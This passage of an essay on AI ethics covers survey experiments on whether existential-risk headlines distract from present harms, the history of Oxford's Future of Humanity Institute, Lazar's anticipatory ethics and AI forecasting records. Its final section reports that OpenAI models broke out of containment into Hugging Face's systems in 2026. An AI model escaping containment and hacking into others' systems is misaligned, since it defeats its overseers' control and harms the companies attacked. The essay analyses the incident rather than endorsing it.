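Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was to happen within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table shows how much the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
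|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

*Not statistically significant after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested.

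The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants consistently rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study favours the critics. It narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale, which could be chance and would be small even if real. The paper's title is slightly stronger than its results, since Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

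Five headlines are also a weak substitute for years of news coverage. A more serious limit is that the survey didn't make people choose between worries. Someone can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less concerned about biased hiring software, but a regulator with twenty staff has to choose what they work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible.

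Experts do not divide neatly into two camps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to pick the three of 24 risk areas that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Random choices would have given each area 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Several of these areas cover harms that are already happening and might become much worse, so it is hard to assign them to either side of the dispute.

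Warnings of extinction may also do little to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that such warnings have not produced lasting mobilisation, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern. If they are right, campaigners who fear a catastrophe have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

### From enhancement to AI at Oxford

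The history of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute shows how people and money moved towards catastrophic risk. When Roache answered Nordmann in 2008, she was working there with Nick Bostrom, one of the writers Nordmann had criticised. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 to promote human enhancement. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Julian Savulescu told Bostrom that the entrepreneur James Martin wanted to fund research on the future at Oxford. The institute opened in 2005 with Martin's money.

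Sandberg (2024), one of the institute's first researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that its first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, in which the Oxford group covered cognitive enhancement. Bostrom and Ord's reversal test and Bostrom and Roache's overview of enhancement ethics date from this period. The subject interested the staff, and academic funders would support it. Sandberg recalls that the institute was short of money and sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

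By 2010 the institute was winding down its work on cognitive enhancement. Its members had come to think that enhancement would matter much less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI, and Sandberg adds that the academic debate had settled into fixed positions. In 2009 Bostrom had begun a book on existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The chapter on AI grew into its own book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

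The largest grants came after this change of subject, so they cannot explain it. Until 2016 the institute's money came mainly from Martin's school at Oxford, an insurance company and a few private donors. The foundation Open Philanthropy then gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, though much of the second grant went unspent because the university restricted hiring. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Its AI governance team left in 2021 to become an independent centre, and the university closed the rest of the institute in April 2024 after a long conflict over administration.

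Open Philanthropy made these grants as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. Without the institute, it would probably have spent the money on other such risks, not on discrimination or surveillance. If the grants displaced work on those problems, they probably did so indirectly, as with the genome project's ethics budget, by drawing young researchers towards one set of questions.

Opponents of genetic enhancement regard this history as evidence against the warnings about AI. *End of the Future of Humanity*, published in the Center for Genetics and Society's Biopolitical Times, called the institute's interests "an interlocking bouquet of pernicious ideologies". The history shows that a few people had great influence over which questions others asked about AI, but not that their answers were wrong. These people had mostly defended enhancement against those who wanted to restrain it,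 but they were among the first to warn of the danger of AI.

They did bring a way of reasoning with them. Sandberg explains that if one factor is many orders of magnitude larger than another, even great uncertainty may not change which matters more. This shortcut is useful when both factors are well established, but with speculative harms it favours whoever imagines the largest one. Bostrom saw this problem, and in 2009 wrote about "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems worth more than the wallet. The institute partly addressed the problem by working only on questions where it thought analysis could make progress.

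Most bioethicists who took up AI came to it in a different way. Effy Vayena and David Magnus, for example, worked on guidelines and research review, which mainly concern systems that people are already building.

### Lazar's technological horizon

The philosopher Seth Lazar proposed a more disciplined way of looking ahead in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. He thinks ethicists should try to anticipate a technology's effects when four conditions hold: the technology is improving rapidly, discoveries could soon spread through society, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people can influence the outcome in advance.

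AI is clearly improving rapidly. Many people would have said the same of cloning in 1997, after Dolly, but scientists then took sixteen years to clone a human embryo. The judgement is safer for AI because it rests on steady progress across many tests rather than a single success.

Lazar admits that the condition about speed of deployment is contentious. He points out that Microsoft and Amazon can use a software update to put a new model into products that millions of people already own. The model reaches users quickly, but courts and hospitals may still take years to change how they work. AI also meets the condition about extreme outcomes, but so did grey goo. Anyone can imagine an extreme outcome, so that condition is only useful in combination with the others.

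Lazar contrasts AI with cloning to show that people can influence AI in advance. Ethicists could advise on whether to permit cloning, he says, but they could not intervene in the process itself, whereas they can help to design AI systems and decide what to build with them. Jan Leike's career supports this view. After a period at Bostrom's institute, he helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. Every major language model now relies on this method.

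However, the contrast with biology is only a matter of degree. Biologists have also tried to build safety into the design, as with Sydney Brenner's weakened bacteria and the pigs that eGenesis breeds without working retroviruses. Someone who wants to redesign a commercial language model usually needs a job at the company or at least its cooperation, and Gebru's case shows that the company can withdraw both.

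Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is algorithmic discrimination. He argues that biased systems have done less damage than readers of the literature might have feared, because researchers exposed the danger early and found ways to reduce it. He may well be right, but he gives no estimate of the harm they prevented, and modest harm alone doesn't show that a warning worked. Some of the research was also not very anticipatory. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru, for example, were testing products already on sale when they showed in 2018 that face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

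Lazar would limit anticipation to the "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that we can reasonably understand from what we know about present AI systems and institutions. He takes a plausible extension of an existing system, assumes most of society stays the same, and looks for features that make good or bad results more likely, without trying to predict how everything will turn out. For example, a few large companies already control the main online platforms. If AI agents that act for users run on those platforms, they will probably give the companies still more power.

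Lazar claims that conditional statements of this kind "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". That is too strong, because Nordmann had already described how writers drop the "if" from such statements, and both newspapers and academics did so in the debate over smart drugs. Lazar's method makes the mistake easier to notice, but readers can still make it. He also dismisses the complaint about distraction as "wrong on every level", but he makes a better point when he says that only evidence can settle whether one cause takes attention from another.

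Transformative AI is the hard case for this approach. Lazar defines it as AI that rapidly changes nearly every part of society and has capabilities we can hardly foresee in detail. He compares predicting its effects to predicting what would happen if a genie granted someone infinite wishes, and he thinks trying to see past the horizon is generally a bad strategy. Even so, he concludes that transformative AI is probably within the horizon. He expects it to resemble present systems, to come from the companies that now lead the field, and to arrive in a world much like today's.

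Lazar's expectation about the systems has held up well so far, because AI has continued to improve through extensions of existing methods. The other half of his case is weaker because, as he partly concedes, nobody can hold the rest of society fixed while studying a technology that changes nearly everything. His safest proposal, to criticise companies' stated plans, avoids this problem. Critics can already ask a company that says it is building a superintelligence how a democratic public would keep control of it, and they do not need a forecast to see that the company has no answer.

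### Forecasts that were too slow

The case for looking ahead also depends on how good people are at predicting AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised in six months arrived in six to 18 months.

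Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% that September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, with a computer-checked proof.

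The longer record includes prominent optimistic forecasts that failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five famous predictions and found only one correct. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's view that hospitals would soon not need radiologists. Neither site can show how often forecasters are wrong, because the first lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, and the second selects the most prominent claims. Todd's sample favors the optimists, because it covers a short period of unusually fast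 progress.

Anyone who had learned from biomedicine to discount such promises would have made poor predictions during that period. Imutran expected pig organs to be in patients within about a year, but it took 26 years. Someone who expected the same proportional delay from an AI company would have thought a promise for the next six months would take more than a decade to come true.

Researchers can learn from failure faster in AI than in xenotransplantation. A transplant team has to breed animals, wait for rejection or infection, and get permission before it tries again. An AI laboratory can run thousands of experiments in a week, measure the results at once, and copy whatever works. Biologists also faced obstacles they had not yet discovered, such as the immune reactions that appeared once hyperacute rejection was under control. For several years AI developers have improved their systems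 by doing more of what already worked, though this may not continue.

How much to doubt a forecast about AI depends on what it predicts. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and they were right. Hinton's prediction about radiologists combined a claim about what software could do with a claim about what hospitals would do, and hospitals change slowly whatever the software can do. The habit of doubting medical forecasts is more useful for claims about what institutions will do than for claims about what software can do.

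### An escape, and the slower effects

When asked in 2016 about AI wiping out humanity, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, replied by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues treat this as a version of the argument that people will have many chances to intervene before a disaster. People did notice when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, but by then the models had got past a barrier meant to contain them.

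Even people who dislike talk of killer machines accept that AIs hacking their way out of containment is now a real hazard. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, thinks that science-fiction scenarios distort policy. In *Big AI to humanity* (2026), he criticised a newspaper article that imagined rogue AIs escaping this way and then designing a supervirus, but he said the escape was plausible and already happening.

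The incident confirms one step toward the speculative harms, but it does not show that a model wanted power, could have resisted being switched off or could have made a virus. In the earlier example of a harm that needs four uncertain steps, each with an even chance, learning that the first has happened doubles the probability of the harm from about 6% to 12.5%. That is a large change for anyone deciding how to spend their time, though the harm remains unlikely. The break-in also harmed Hugging Face, so a critic who wants ethicists to study only what has already happened would now have to include it.

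Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, try to take both the technology and the obstacles to its use seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. AI may discover drugs much faster, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. People who expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases ignore this delay, while defenders of existing institutions often point it out and go no further. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. They also doubt that success on tests with checkable answers carries over to open-ended work, because expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote for them.

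Their account fits what has happened to jobs and economic growth so far. It fits some dangers less well, because a model can be used to break into a company's computers even if the company has never adopted it. This may be why they consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. By resilience they mean the ability of the rest of society to withstand misuse and accidents. They assume that highly capable models will remain widely available, so they want protection that still works when a developer's safeguards fail. One example would be better security at a company like Hugging Face, which would also help against human hackers.
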